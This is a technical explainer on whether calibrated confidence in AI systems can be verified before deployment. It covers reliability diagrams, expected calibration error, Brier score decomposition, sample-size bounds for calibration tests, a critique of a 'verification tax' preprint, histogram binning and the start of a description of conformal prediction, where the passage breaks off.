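# Whether calibrated uncertainty in AI systems can be verified before deployment, and the standards that would require it

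## What calibration is and what verifying it would mean

A predictor is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated at that figure if it rains on about thirty of them. Many AI systems also attach probabilities to their outputs. An image classifier gives each possible diagnosis a score, and a chatbot can put a percentage beside its answer. A system's stated confidence is the probability it gives that an output is correct. The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. Glenn Brier published a way of scoring probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers still use it.

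*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads retinal scans. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a yes-or-no classifier would clear them both. The percentages help only if they match how often such patients have the disease, and a hospital would want to know that before using the system. Developers currently offer little evidence of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. Whether a developer could prove calibration before release depends first on what exactly it would have to show.

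### The definition and the reliability diagram

The standard formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct, given stated confidence p) = p

Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The probability is over a joint distribution of inputs and true answers, so the definition assumes some population of cases. It also applies to groups of answers, so a tester can learn almost nothing from one wrong answer at 80%. Because confidence is a continuous number, few test cases share exactly the same value. Testers therefore can't compute the left-hand side directly from a finite sample, and instead approximate it by grouping cases with similar confidence.

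A reliability diagram displays the result. The tester needs a set of outputs that have each been labeled correct or incorrect. She sorts them by stated confidence into bins, say ten bins each 0.1 wide, and plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its average confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated system produces points along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% correct answers sits 15 percentage points below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds. A large gap at 0.6 may come from eleven answers while the top bin holds ten thousand, so a careful tester includes a histogram of the confidence values next to the diagram.

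Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the tester draws the bins. Thompson and Desai (2026) point out in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* that, in a choice among several classes, it uses only the probability of the top class. It also tends to be above zero on a finite sample even when the system has no calibration error, and this bias affects how large a test must be.

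A system's accuracy does not show how well calibrated it is, so calibration has to be measured for each system. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on a standard set of images. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), however, reports that some newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

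### Same accuracy, same calibration, different usefulness

A system can have zero calibration error without distinguishing its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. For example, two systems might answer the same questions. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. System B gives half of its answers a confidence of 90% and the rest 50%, and is right at exactly those rates. Both systems are right 70% of the time overall, and both have zero calibration error.

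Brier's score separates them. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

In every ten of System A's answers, the seven right ones score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the three wrong ones score 0.7² = 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. System B's answers at 90% confidence average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 and its answers at 50% score 0.25 each, so its overall score is 0.17.

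A little algebra explains the difference. Take all the cases with the same stated confidence p, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average squared difference is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which rearranges to a(1 − a) + (p − a)². The second term vanishes only when confidence equals accuracy, so no one can expect to improve the score by stating anything other than the true rate. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Now average over all the groups. The average of a(1 − a) equals the same expression for the overall accuracy, minus the variance of a from group to group. That gives the three-part split which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Allan Murphy's work of 1973:

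Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − a)², a squared measure of calibration error, and despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, in other words how far stated confidence separates the cases that turn out right from those that turn out wrong. Uncertainty here means only the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, which is also the score of a system that states the overall accuracy every time. (With real data and wide bins the sum does not come out so neatly, and according to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) the exact form of the terms is still in dispute.)

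For both systems the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and reliability is zero. System A has no resolution, so its score stays at 0.21. System B's two groups each lie 0.2 away from the overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and its score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. In use, the owner of System B can accept the 90% answers and send the others to a person, which cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 30% to 10%. The owner of System A can't use its confidence scores to decide which answers to check first.

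System C gives the same answers as B but with inflated confidence, reporting 100% where B reports 90% and 80% where B reports 50%.

| System | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 70% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

System C sorts good answers from bad exactly as well as B, yet its Brier score is slightly worse than A's. The score combines qualities that a regulator may want to measure separately. High accuracy can also keep the score low even when a system is overconfident and has no resolution. For example, a system that is right 94% of the time and claims certainty on every answer scores 0.06, far better than B. A low Brier score therefore does not prove calibration, and a test report should give reliability and resolution separately.

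Accuracy and calibration can also vary independently in real systems. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices judged images of white blood cells with the help of a neural network that was right 94% of the time. Some participants saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy and had a reliability term of 0.036. Others saw probabilities that had been recalibrated, meaning adjusted after training, to match its accuracy. The network's accuracy was the same in both conditions.

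### Randomness in the case and ignorance in the model

None of these measures distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads X-rays to predict whether a bone will need a cast, and that gives a certain group of scans a 50% probability. The scans may be ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model cannot tell which is which, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic.

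A calibration test gives the same result either way. Half of the patients whose scans were rated 50% needed a cast, so the tester records a gap of zero. The Brier score is also 0.25 in both situations. But the remedies differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that a language model should abstain when a question is ambiguous, whereas further training or a document search may help when the model lacks the facts.

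Ahdritz and colleagues show that a second label would reveal the difference. Suppose two doctors independently judge each scan. On ambiguous scans they disagree half the time, while on clear-cut scans they always agree, whatever the model made of them. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, put the same point as a sum. Write f for the true probability that a given scan leads to a cast, and a for the average of f over the group. Then

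a(1 − a) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average of f(1 − f) is the aleatoric part, and the variance is the epistemic part. When a is one half, the total is 0.25, which is all aleatoric for the ambiguous scans and all epistemic for the clear-cut ones. Single labels are enough to estimate only the total, but pairs of labels also give the split, because two independent labels for the same scan disagree at a rate of twice the average of f(1 − f). Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a second label can't be drawn for a health outcome, because it happens only once per patient.

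The border between the two kinds also depends on the model of analysis. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat even odds. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it that way. The paper constructs an uncertainty that no amount of data from ordinary use can reduce but that one observation of a different sort eliminates. Similarly, a single side-view X-ray might help where a million more front views would not. A rule requiring developers to report epistemic uncertainty separately would therefore demand more than a calibration test delivers, and would have to specify which definition applies.

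### The other meaning of calibration

Engineers and inspectors already use the word calibration in a different sense. The 2012 edition of the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines calibration as an operation. A laboratory compares an instrument's readings with reference standards under specified conditions, then uses the comparison to convert readings into results. A thermometer that reads two degrees high has been calibrated once the laboratory has measured and recorded that error. The laboratory doesn't have to correct the thermometer, and the definition includes a warning not to confuse calibration with adjustment.

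Statistical calibration is a property that documentation alone does not confer. System C remains miscalibrated, however carefully its owner records the 10-point and 30-point gaps, until someone changes the scores or gives users a table for correcting them. Developers also cannot simply borrow the metrologists' procedures, because most classifiers output a category such as "diseased", which has no magnitude, and the 2012 vocabulary excludes such properties from measurement. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, found that neither the vocabulary nor its companion guide on uncertainty covers how to evaluate uncertainty for these properties. That may change, because a draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has a new chapter on them, with entries for "examination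 uncertainty" and "examination calibration".

Metrology has a good definition of verification, which it distinguishes from calibration: "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". For an AI system, the requirement would be that calibration error stays within a specified limit on a specified population, and the evidence would be the result of a test with a known chance of being wrong.

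### What a calibration claim has to name

Suppose the vendor of System A says that "the model is calibrated". This statement doesn't specify a requirement, and it leaves out six things an assessor would need to test it.

She needs to know which confidence signal the vendor means. A language model can give internal probabilities for its words and also state a percentage in its answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one may be well calibrated while the other is not. She also needs to know what counts as an error. If strict graders accept 70% of System A's answers and lenient graders accept 80%, the calibration error for the same answers is either zero or 0.10, depending on the graders.

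She also needs a declared population, meaning the inputs, users and conditions of use for which the vendor makes the claim. Suppose there are two kinds of questions, easy ones that System A gets right 90% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 50% of the time. On an equal mix, its constant 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. On a mix with 80% hard questions, its accuracy drops to 58% and its calibration error rises to 0.12, although the system has not changed. If System B gives 90% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, it stays calibrated on both mixes. A calibration test on the equal mix alone would not distinguish the two systems.

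The claim also needs a tolerance, the largest calibration error it allows. Guo and colleagues consider perfect calibration impossible in practice, so a claim without a tolerance is either false or empty. Metrologists similarly set a "target measurement uncertainty", an upper limit based on the intended use. The claim must state which measure the tolerance applies to. System C has an ECE of 0.20, a maximum calibration error of 0.30 and a reliability term of 0.05, so whether it met a limit of 0.1 would depend on which measure the assessor picked.

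The claim also needs a level of statistical confidence, because test results vary by chance. Among 100 answers given at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system will get 74 or fewer right in about one sample out of eleven, and a miscalibrated system will sometimes look perfect. The claim therefore has to state the maximum risk that a miscalibrated system passes the test. This statistical confidence is a property of the test and is separate from the confidence the system attaches to its answers. Finally, the claim has to state how long it remains valid, since models, users and inputs change after release.

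Until the vendor commits to all six, no result can count against the claim, because a bad one might reflect the wrong population, overly strict graders, or bad luck in a small sample. For the retinal system, a complete claim might read: "For adults referred by family doctors to the eye clinics of one region and photographed there with one named camera, the percentage on the doctor's screen has an ECE of at most 0.03 over ten equal-width bins, counting a result as correct when it agrees with the majority of three specialists. The test supports this at 95% statistical confidence, and the claim lapses after twelve months or when the developer changes the model." These figures are invented, and a clinician might dispute them all. But unlike the vendor's original four words, this claim could be rejected by an assessor who collected the scans and had three specialists read them.

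## How many labelled cases a calibration test needs

Every case in a calibration test needs a label. For the retinal system, three specialists must read each scan, so the number of scans largely determines what the test costs and whether anyone runs it. The number needed depends mostly on how small an error the tester wants to rule out. It also depends on how calibration is measured, and for some measures no number of cases is enough.

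### A single confidence level

Suppose a system gives 500 answers at 99% confidence and five of them are wrong. The observed error rate matches the 1% implied by the stated confidence, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The system could therefore be making errors anywhere from a third as often as its confidence implies to more than twice as often.

To show that the error rate is at most 1%, a tester can count error-free answers. If the true rate were 1%, a run of n answers without an error would have probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 error-free answers are enough. One error raises the requirement to 473 answers, and two raise it to 628. But a perfectly calibrated system errs on 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, so it would fail the 300-answer test about 95% of the time.

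A tolerance solves this by setting the limit above the stated error rate. Suppose the claim is that answers at 99% confidence are wrong at most 2% of the time. The tester labels 1,000 answers and accepts the claim if no more than 12 are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 2% then passes about 4% of the time, while a calibrated system, with a true error rate of 1%, passes about 79% of the time. With a limit of 1.5%, a test with the same pass rates would need more than 3,000 answers.

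### The whole range of confidence

To find the ECE, a tester has to do something similar at every confidence level, and the random errors accumulate. If a perfectly calibrated system with an accuracy near 80% is tested on 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds 100 cases, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04. The average deviation is about 0.8 of that, so a typical bin lies about 0.032 from the diagonal. ECE counts gaps in both directions as positive, so they can't cancel out, and the measured ECE averages about 0.032 although the true figure is zero. The retinal claim set its tolerance at 0.03, so a tester who simply compared the measured ECE with that tolerance would fail a perfectly calibrated system more often than not.

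This chance ECE shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per bin. It is about 0.01 with 10,000 cases split across ten bins, and about 0.10 with 1,000 cases split across a hundred bins.

Wide bins therefore reduce the noise, but they can hide real error. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 70% to 80%. Half of its answers have 72% confidence and are right 82% of the time, and the other half have 78% confidence and are right 68% of the time. The confidence is off by 10 points in both halves, but the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the tester records no gap. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) credits Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) with showing that a binned ECE can understate the true error by any amount.

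Noise can even make a miscalibrated system look better calibrated than a perfectly calibrated one. Lee and colleagues construct a system whose scores lie too close to 50% and compare it with a perfectly calibrated system that gives the same scores. With a certain number of bins and a large sample, the usual binned estimate of squared calibration error is lower, on average, for the miscalibrated system. Outcomes vary most when the true probability is 50%. The miscalibrated system's true rates are further from 50% than its scores, so its labels contain less noise, and in this example that lowers the estimate by more than the miscalibration raises it.

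T-Cal, the test that gives the paper its name, corrects for this. Squaring a bin's average gap produces two kinds of terms. The first kind is each case's own squared difference between label and score, which is never negative. The second is the product of the differences for two separate cases, which averages zero if the system is calibrated. T-Cal keeps only the products. To set the threshold for a suspicious result, the tester draws a new set of scores at random from the system's own, with repeats allowed, and gives each one a random label, treating the score as the true probability. The tester does this thousands of times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the real result exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the tester concludes that the system is miscalibrated.

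When Lee and colleagues tested calibration on 8,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, some recalibration methods ranked differently than they did by expected calibration error (ECE). One version of a 56-layer network had an ECE of 1.84%, and the test found no significant evidence that it was miscalibrated. Another version of the same network failed despite a lower ECE of 1.57%. Part of the reason may be that the second version gave only a few distinct scores, so Lee and colleagues used a different test for it.

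### Why passing such a test is not verification

T-Cal tests the hypothesis that a system is perfectly calibrated. Lee and colleagues warn that failing to reject this hypothesis does not establish calibration, although their results tables mark such systems "accept". They also suggest that users may treat the system as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That is reasonable for researchers comparing methods, but it would be a poor rule for approving a product, because a weak test can miss real miscalibration.

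Suppose a system is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. A tester labels 20 answers and rejects calibration if five or more are wrong, which keeps the rate of false alarms below 5%. The overconfident system passes this test 63% of the time. If the tester instead labels 200 answers and rejects calibration when 28 or more are wrong, it passes about 1% of the time. This kind of test therefore gives developers an incentive to label as few cases as possible.

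The alternative is to assume that the error exceeds the tolerance, and to approve the system only if the data rule that out. The test with 1,000 answers at 99% confidence worked this way. A small sample makes approval less likely, so the developer has a reason to label more cases.

The retinal claim can be tested the same way because its ten bins are fixed in advance. Chance tends to raise the measured ECE, so the measured value is rarely far below the true one. With n cases and an accuracy near 80%, it falls more than 1.645 × √(0.16 ÷ n) below the true binned value in at most about 5% of samples. The assessor can add this margin to the measured ECE and approve the claim if the total is no more than 0.03. With 1,000 scans, the margin is 0.021 and chance alone adds about 0.03 to the measured ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated system would almost never pass. With 5,000 scans, the margin is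 0.009 and chance adds about 0.014, so a perfectly calibrated system would pass about 97% of the time. If three specialists read each scan, 5,000 scans require 15,000 readings.

A different method tests the whole reliability curve and needs no bins. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a band that contains the true curve with a guaranteed probability, even in a finite sample. If the band lies within the tolerance of the diagonal, the assessor can conclude that the calibration error is within tolerance. They assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which would exclude the bin described above, where answers at 78% were right less often than answers at 72%. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends this approach from yes-or-no outcomes to estimates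 of other averages. An assessor could also require the upper end of a confidence interval for the error itself to be below the tolerance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives such an interval for a squared version of ECE, and its examples include percentages that language models state in words.

### What an assumption of smoothness buys

A claim about ten fixed bins gives no assurance about calibration inside each bin. A claim about the underlying curve would, but Lee and colleagues prove that no finite sample can support one without further assumptions. If a system's accuracy zigzagged above and below the diagonal thousands of times as confidence rose, a sample would contain at most a case or two from each zigzag, and the errors would look like chance. In the worst case, for an ECE of 0.1, any test with a 5% false alarm rate misses the error at least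 95% of the time, however many cases the tester labels, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

The usual remedy is to assume that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes gradually, by at most a fixed multiple of the change in confidence (a Lipschitz condition). Cases with similar confidence then provide information about each other. For two classes, the smallest ECE that a tester can reliably detect with n cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many cases. T-Cal achieves this rate with roughly n^(2/5) bins, which is about 15 for 1,000 cases and 40 for 10,000. Many published results use 15 bins regardless of sample size.

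A calibration test needs many more cases when there are more classes. In general, the detectable error shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)), where n is the number of labelled cases, K is the number of classes and s measures smoothness, with s = 1 for the Lipschitz case. When a tester checks all the probabilities in a ten-class problem, halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as many cases. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues test only the confidence in the top answer, which reduces the problem to two classes.

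No one can confirm the smoothness assumption from the sample. Lee and colleagues offer a rough argument that it is plausible for neural networks, but concede that the argument rests on something essentially unverifiable. They expect the assumption to fail badly for some other models, such as decision trees trained on discrete features. If it fails, the tester still gets no more false alarms than planned but may miss real miscalibration, which is the worse mistake for a regulator.

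A developer can avoid the assumption by restricting the scores a system can give. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that ECE is testable when the scores take discrete values, but not in general. A system that rounds its confidence to ten levels therefore needs only ten single-level tests. Rounding gives users less detail, and the calibration claim then covers only the rounded scores, not the original ones.

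### Distance to calibration and the cost to users

Another option is to replace ECE with a measure that is easier to test. ECE can jump when scores barely change. Suppose a system gives 51% confidence to half of its answers, all of which are right, and 49% to the other half, all of which are wrong. Its ECE is 0.49. If the developer changes every score to 50%, the ECE drops to zero.

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, use the distance to calibration instead. This is the smallest average amount by which someone would have to move the scores to make them perfectly calibrated:

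distance = minimum of the average of |u − v|

Here v is the stated confidence, and u is any replacement that is calibrated for the same outcomes. In the example, the distance is at most 0.01.

The tester must approve a perfectly calibrated system and reject one whose distance from calibration is ε or more, and it must be right at least two times in three. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable with a modest number of extra cases. About 1/ε² cases are enough, with no assumption of smoothness, and no method can work with substantially fewer. This is because if a system always gives an event a probability of 50% plus ε, checking whether the event happens that often or only half the time amounts to telling a biased coin from a fair one, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. For ε = 0.03, 1/ε² is about 1,100, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how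 the number of cases grows as ε shrinks and does not give an exact sample size.

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so verification needs a test that tolerates some error. Hu and colleagues also analyse a test that must approve any distance up to ε₂ and reject any distance of ε₁ or more, which takes about 1/(ε₁ − ε₂)² cases. Verifying a system with a true distance of 0.02 against a tolerance of 0.03 therefore takes about as many cases as verifying a perfect system against a tolerance of 0.01. For several other measures, including binned and smoothed variants of ECE, they prove that even the simpler, non-tolerant test takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 cases, which matches the rate in T-Cal.

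The number of cases needed also varies among other measures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents one that testers can estimate to within ε from about 1/ε² cases. By contrast, *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) studies a version of the distance that also takes the inputs into account. Under that version, a predictor that gives k different probabilities, all exactly right, can still show a distance of around 1/k in a sample of k³ cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also arrives at a cubic number of cases, but for training a predictor that has to be calibrated within many groups.

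Even when the distance is small, acting on the scores may be unsafe. In the example with 51% and 49%, a user who accepts only answers above 75% confidence would discard every correct answer. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies a measure of this problem called the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user with bounded losses could gain by adjusting the scores before acting on them. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, no adjustment helps and the calibration decision loss is zero.

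If users may adjust the scores in any way, no finite sample is enough to estimate this loss, because it is closely tied to ECE. Gopalan and colleagues show that this remains true even if the adjustments must be smooth. A user's decision depends on which side of a cutoff the adjusted score falls. A smooth function can cross the cutoff many times by tiny amounts, so it can divide any finite set of scores into any pattern of "act" and "don't act", and one of those patterns will fit the sample by luck. Adjustments that keep the scores in order can only move the cutoff, and for these a finite sample is enough. They include the example of changing 51% to 100% and 49% to 0%. A developer could therefore claim that no user would gain more than a certain amount from any order-preserving correction, and an assessor could test that claim.

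*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) goes further, with a measure that covers all adjustments and is testable for every system, provided that users respond to the scores according to a particular rule. The paper also explains why an easily tested measure may give users only a weak guarantee. For the smooth calibration error, a close relative of the distance to calibration, the limit on users' losses depends on the square root of the error. A measured error of 0.01 would guarantee only that losses are at most of the order of 0.1.

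### The "verification tax"

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, returns to ECE and derives how precisely anyone can estimate it. The preprint's main result is that the best guaranteed precision is of the order of

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where m is the number of labeled cases and L is the Lipschitz constant from above. In this formula ε is the system's error rate and not the tolerance, as it was for Hu and colleagues. The formula comes from a compromise over bin width. With B bins, the gap can vary by up to L/B inside a bin, while random noise contributes about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the first quantity and increase the second, and the best balance gives the cube root. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes eight times as many labels.

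Wang calls this figure the verification floor and calculates it for common language-model benchmarks, with L = 1. The floor is 0.022 for all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at an error rate of 15%. It is 0.084 for a single MMLU subject with 250 questions. It is 0.079 for TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and 0.136 for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions. By these figures, most benchmarks are too small to verify a tolerance of 0.03.

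Wang sums up the result as "better models are harder to audit", but this depends on how the regulator sets the tolerance. For a fixed number of labels, the floor falls as errors become rarer. Rearranging the formula for a tolerance δ gives m = Lε/δ³. With L = 1, that works out as follows:

| Error rate | Labels for a tolerance of 0.02 | Labels for a tolerance of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
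| 16% | 20,000 | about 310 |
| 5% | 6,250 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 80,000 |

With a fixed tolerance, more accurate systems need fewer labelled cases to verify. The number rises only if whoever sets the requirement chooses to shrink the tolerance along with the error rate. They have good reason to, because a system that is right 97% of the time when it states 99% confidence is within a tolerance of 0.02 but makes three times as many errors as its users expect.

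The floor is also a worst case, up to constants that the theorem does not specify. It assumes smoothness and that many of the scores lie close to the system's overall accuracy. Wang's data fit the second assumption poorly. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight language model from Meta, answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly, but 77% of its answers had a confidence above 99%. When so many answers share nearly the same score, the test comes close to the single-level case, which is much easier. Wang estimates by resampling that this model's ECE is between 0.113 and 0.124, a margin of about 0.006 either way, while the floor for the same data is 0.025. Resampling measures random variation but not the error from binning, so the true margin is somewhat wider. The estimates of L are also rough. For another model on the same questions, Wang reports 5.0 in one table and 2.45 in another.

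The preprint's claim that seven of eleven major benchmarks cannot support the improvements developers typically report depends on a faulty comparison. Those improvements are gains in benchmark scores, whereas the floor applies to estimates of calibration error, which are much less precise. For example, on the 390 MMLU questions about high school macroeconomics, one model scored 78% and another 89%. Wang marks this difference of 0.11 as noise because it is smaller than the calibration floor of 0.137. Wang's separate formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 0.04, so the difference is clearly real.

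Wang proposes choosing which cases to label. Confidence scores don't require labels, so an assessor can run the system on a large unlabeled pool and label only the most useful cases. The assessor uses half of the labels to find the confidence levels at which the system is clearly overconfident or underconfident, and the rest to measure the gap at those levels. Once the assessor knows the direction of each gap, random errors can cancel out. Wang concludes that the uncertainty then falls to about √(ε/m), whatever the value of L. With 10,000 labels, an error rate of 16% and L = 2.5, the formulas give an uncertainty of 0.004 instead of 0.034.

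Wang's proof of this result wrongly assumes that the curve can stay close to the diagonal only over a narrow range of confidence. Smoothness limits only how fast the curve changes, so it can stay close over a wide range. A well-calibrated system's curve stays close everywhere, in which case the assessor may never learn the direction of the gaps. Wang's trial on MMLU does show smaller errors with chosen cases, at about 0.008 to 0.009 after 2,000 labels. But the three models in the trial had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.26, so the direction was easy to find. A developer seeking approval would presumably submit a much better calibrated system, for which the gain is unproven.

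Wang also calculates that a ten-step AI agent could need 1,024 times as many labels as a single model if every step doubles L. The calculation treats an upper limit on L as its actual value. Wang measured only one real chain, made of two language models, in which L rose from 1.41 to 3.05.

The preprint's references also need checking. The entry for the paper by Hu and colleagues lists co-authors who did not write it. Wang cites that paper as showing that calibration testing needs 1/ε^2.5 labelled cases, but it proves that bound for other measures, and its own test needs only about 1/ε². Wang does not cite T-Cal. Where the preprint overlaps with the papers by Lee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, those papers are safer to rely on.

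### Why a test needs labels

Wang argues that no method can verify calibration without labelled cases, and the core of the argument is sound. It applies to methods developers might use to avoid the expense of labelling, such as checking whether a system gives the same answer when asked several times, or having a second model judge its answers. Suppose a system gives every answer 90% confidence, and that 90% of the answers are right in one possible world but only 60% in another. The system's inputs, outputs, confidence scores and internal workings, including its weights, are the same in both worlds. A method that uses only these must give the same estimate of calibration error in both, however much computation it uses. The true errors are 0 and 0.30, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

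Wang adds some experimental evidence, but it is weaker. In most of the trials, the models' confidence did not correlate significantly with the size of their calibration gaps. However, each correlation was calculated from only a few confidence bins, too few to rule out a relationship.

The argument assumes no prior knowledge of the truth, but a judge model may well have some. If it knows more medicine than the system it is judging, its verdicts act as labels with an unknown error rate. An assessor could measure that rate by comparing the judge's verdicts with specialists' verdicts on a sample of cases, then use the judge on the rest. But specialists would still have to label the sample, and any mistakes in their labels would carry over into the measured calibration error.

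## Guarantees on average, for groups and for single cases

A developer can use labelled cases to correct a system's confidence as well as to test it. Some correction methods come with a distribution-free guarantee, which holds for any model and any population. It assumes only that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same population.

### Recalibrating in bins

Many recalibration methods adjust the scores along a smooth curve. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before they become probabilities, and the developer picks the number that best fits the labelled cases. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that such methods cannot guarantee calibration for every population, however many labelled cases they use. The theorem covers any method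 that never gives two different scores the same adjusted value.

Calibration tests that don't assume smoothness face the same obstacle. If scores can take any value, the true rate could vary sharply between neighbouring scores, and no sample would reveal it. A guarantee that covers such populations and holds with 90% probability must permit an error of at least 0.2, even with unlimited data. This limit is for the worst population, and temperature scaling may still work well on a real one.

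Histogram binning avoids the problem by giving only a few distinct scores. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed it in 2001. The developer sorts the labelled cases by score, cuts them into B bins of equal size and works out the share of positive outcomes in each bin. From then on, the system reports that share as its confidence for any new case whose original score falls in the bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the new confidence is within ε of the true rate in every bin at once, where

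ε = √( ln(2B/α) ÷ (2(n/B − 1)) )

and n is the number of labelled cases. (The formula applies to a version that ignores the cases on the bin boundaries. The original method adds at most about B/n.) With 2,900 cases and ten bins, every bin is within 0.1 of its true rate with 90% probability. To reach the retinal claim's figures of 0.03 and 95%, the developer would need about 33,300 cases. The retinal test in the previous section needed only 5,000, because it limited the average gap and not the largest one, and because it assumed an accuracy near 80%.

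On real data, the method can need fewer labelled cases than the formula requires. Gupta and Ramdas tested it on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, predicting who would default. With 500 labelled cases and ten bins, the confidence was within 0.1 of the true rate for about 90% of customers. Their theory requires 1,500 cases to guarantee that.

The method is attractive to a regulator because it combines recalibration and verification in one step. The formula depends on the procedure and the sample, so an assessor does not have to examine the model. She can instead check that the developer drew the cases at random from the declared population, kept them out of training and chose the number of bins beforehand. A developer might cheat by adding labelled cases until the figures look good, which would invalidate the formula. Gupta and colleagues therefore also derive somewhat wider margins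 that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the developer may stop at any point.

With a single bin, 150 labelled cases are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability, but resolution is lost because every case gets the same confidence, as in System A.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version, called split conformal prediction, works as follows:

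1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of n other labelled cases, the calibration sample.
3. Sort the sizes of the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and let q be the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For each new patient, report the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

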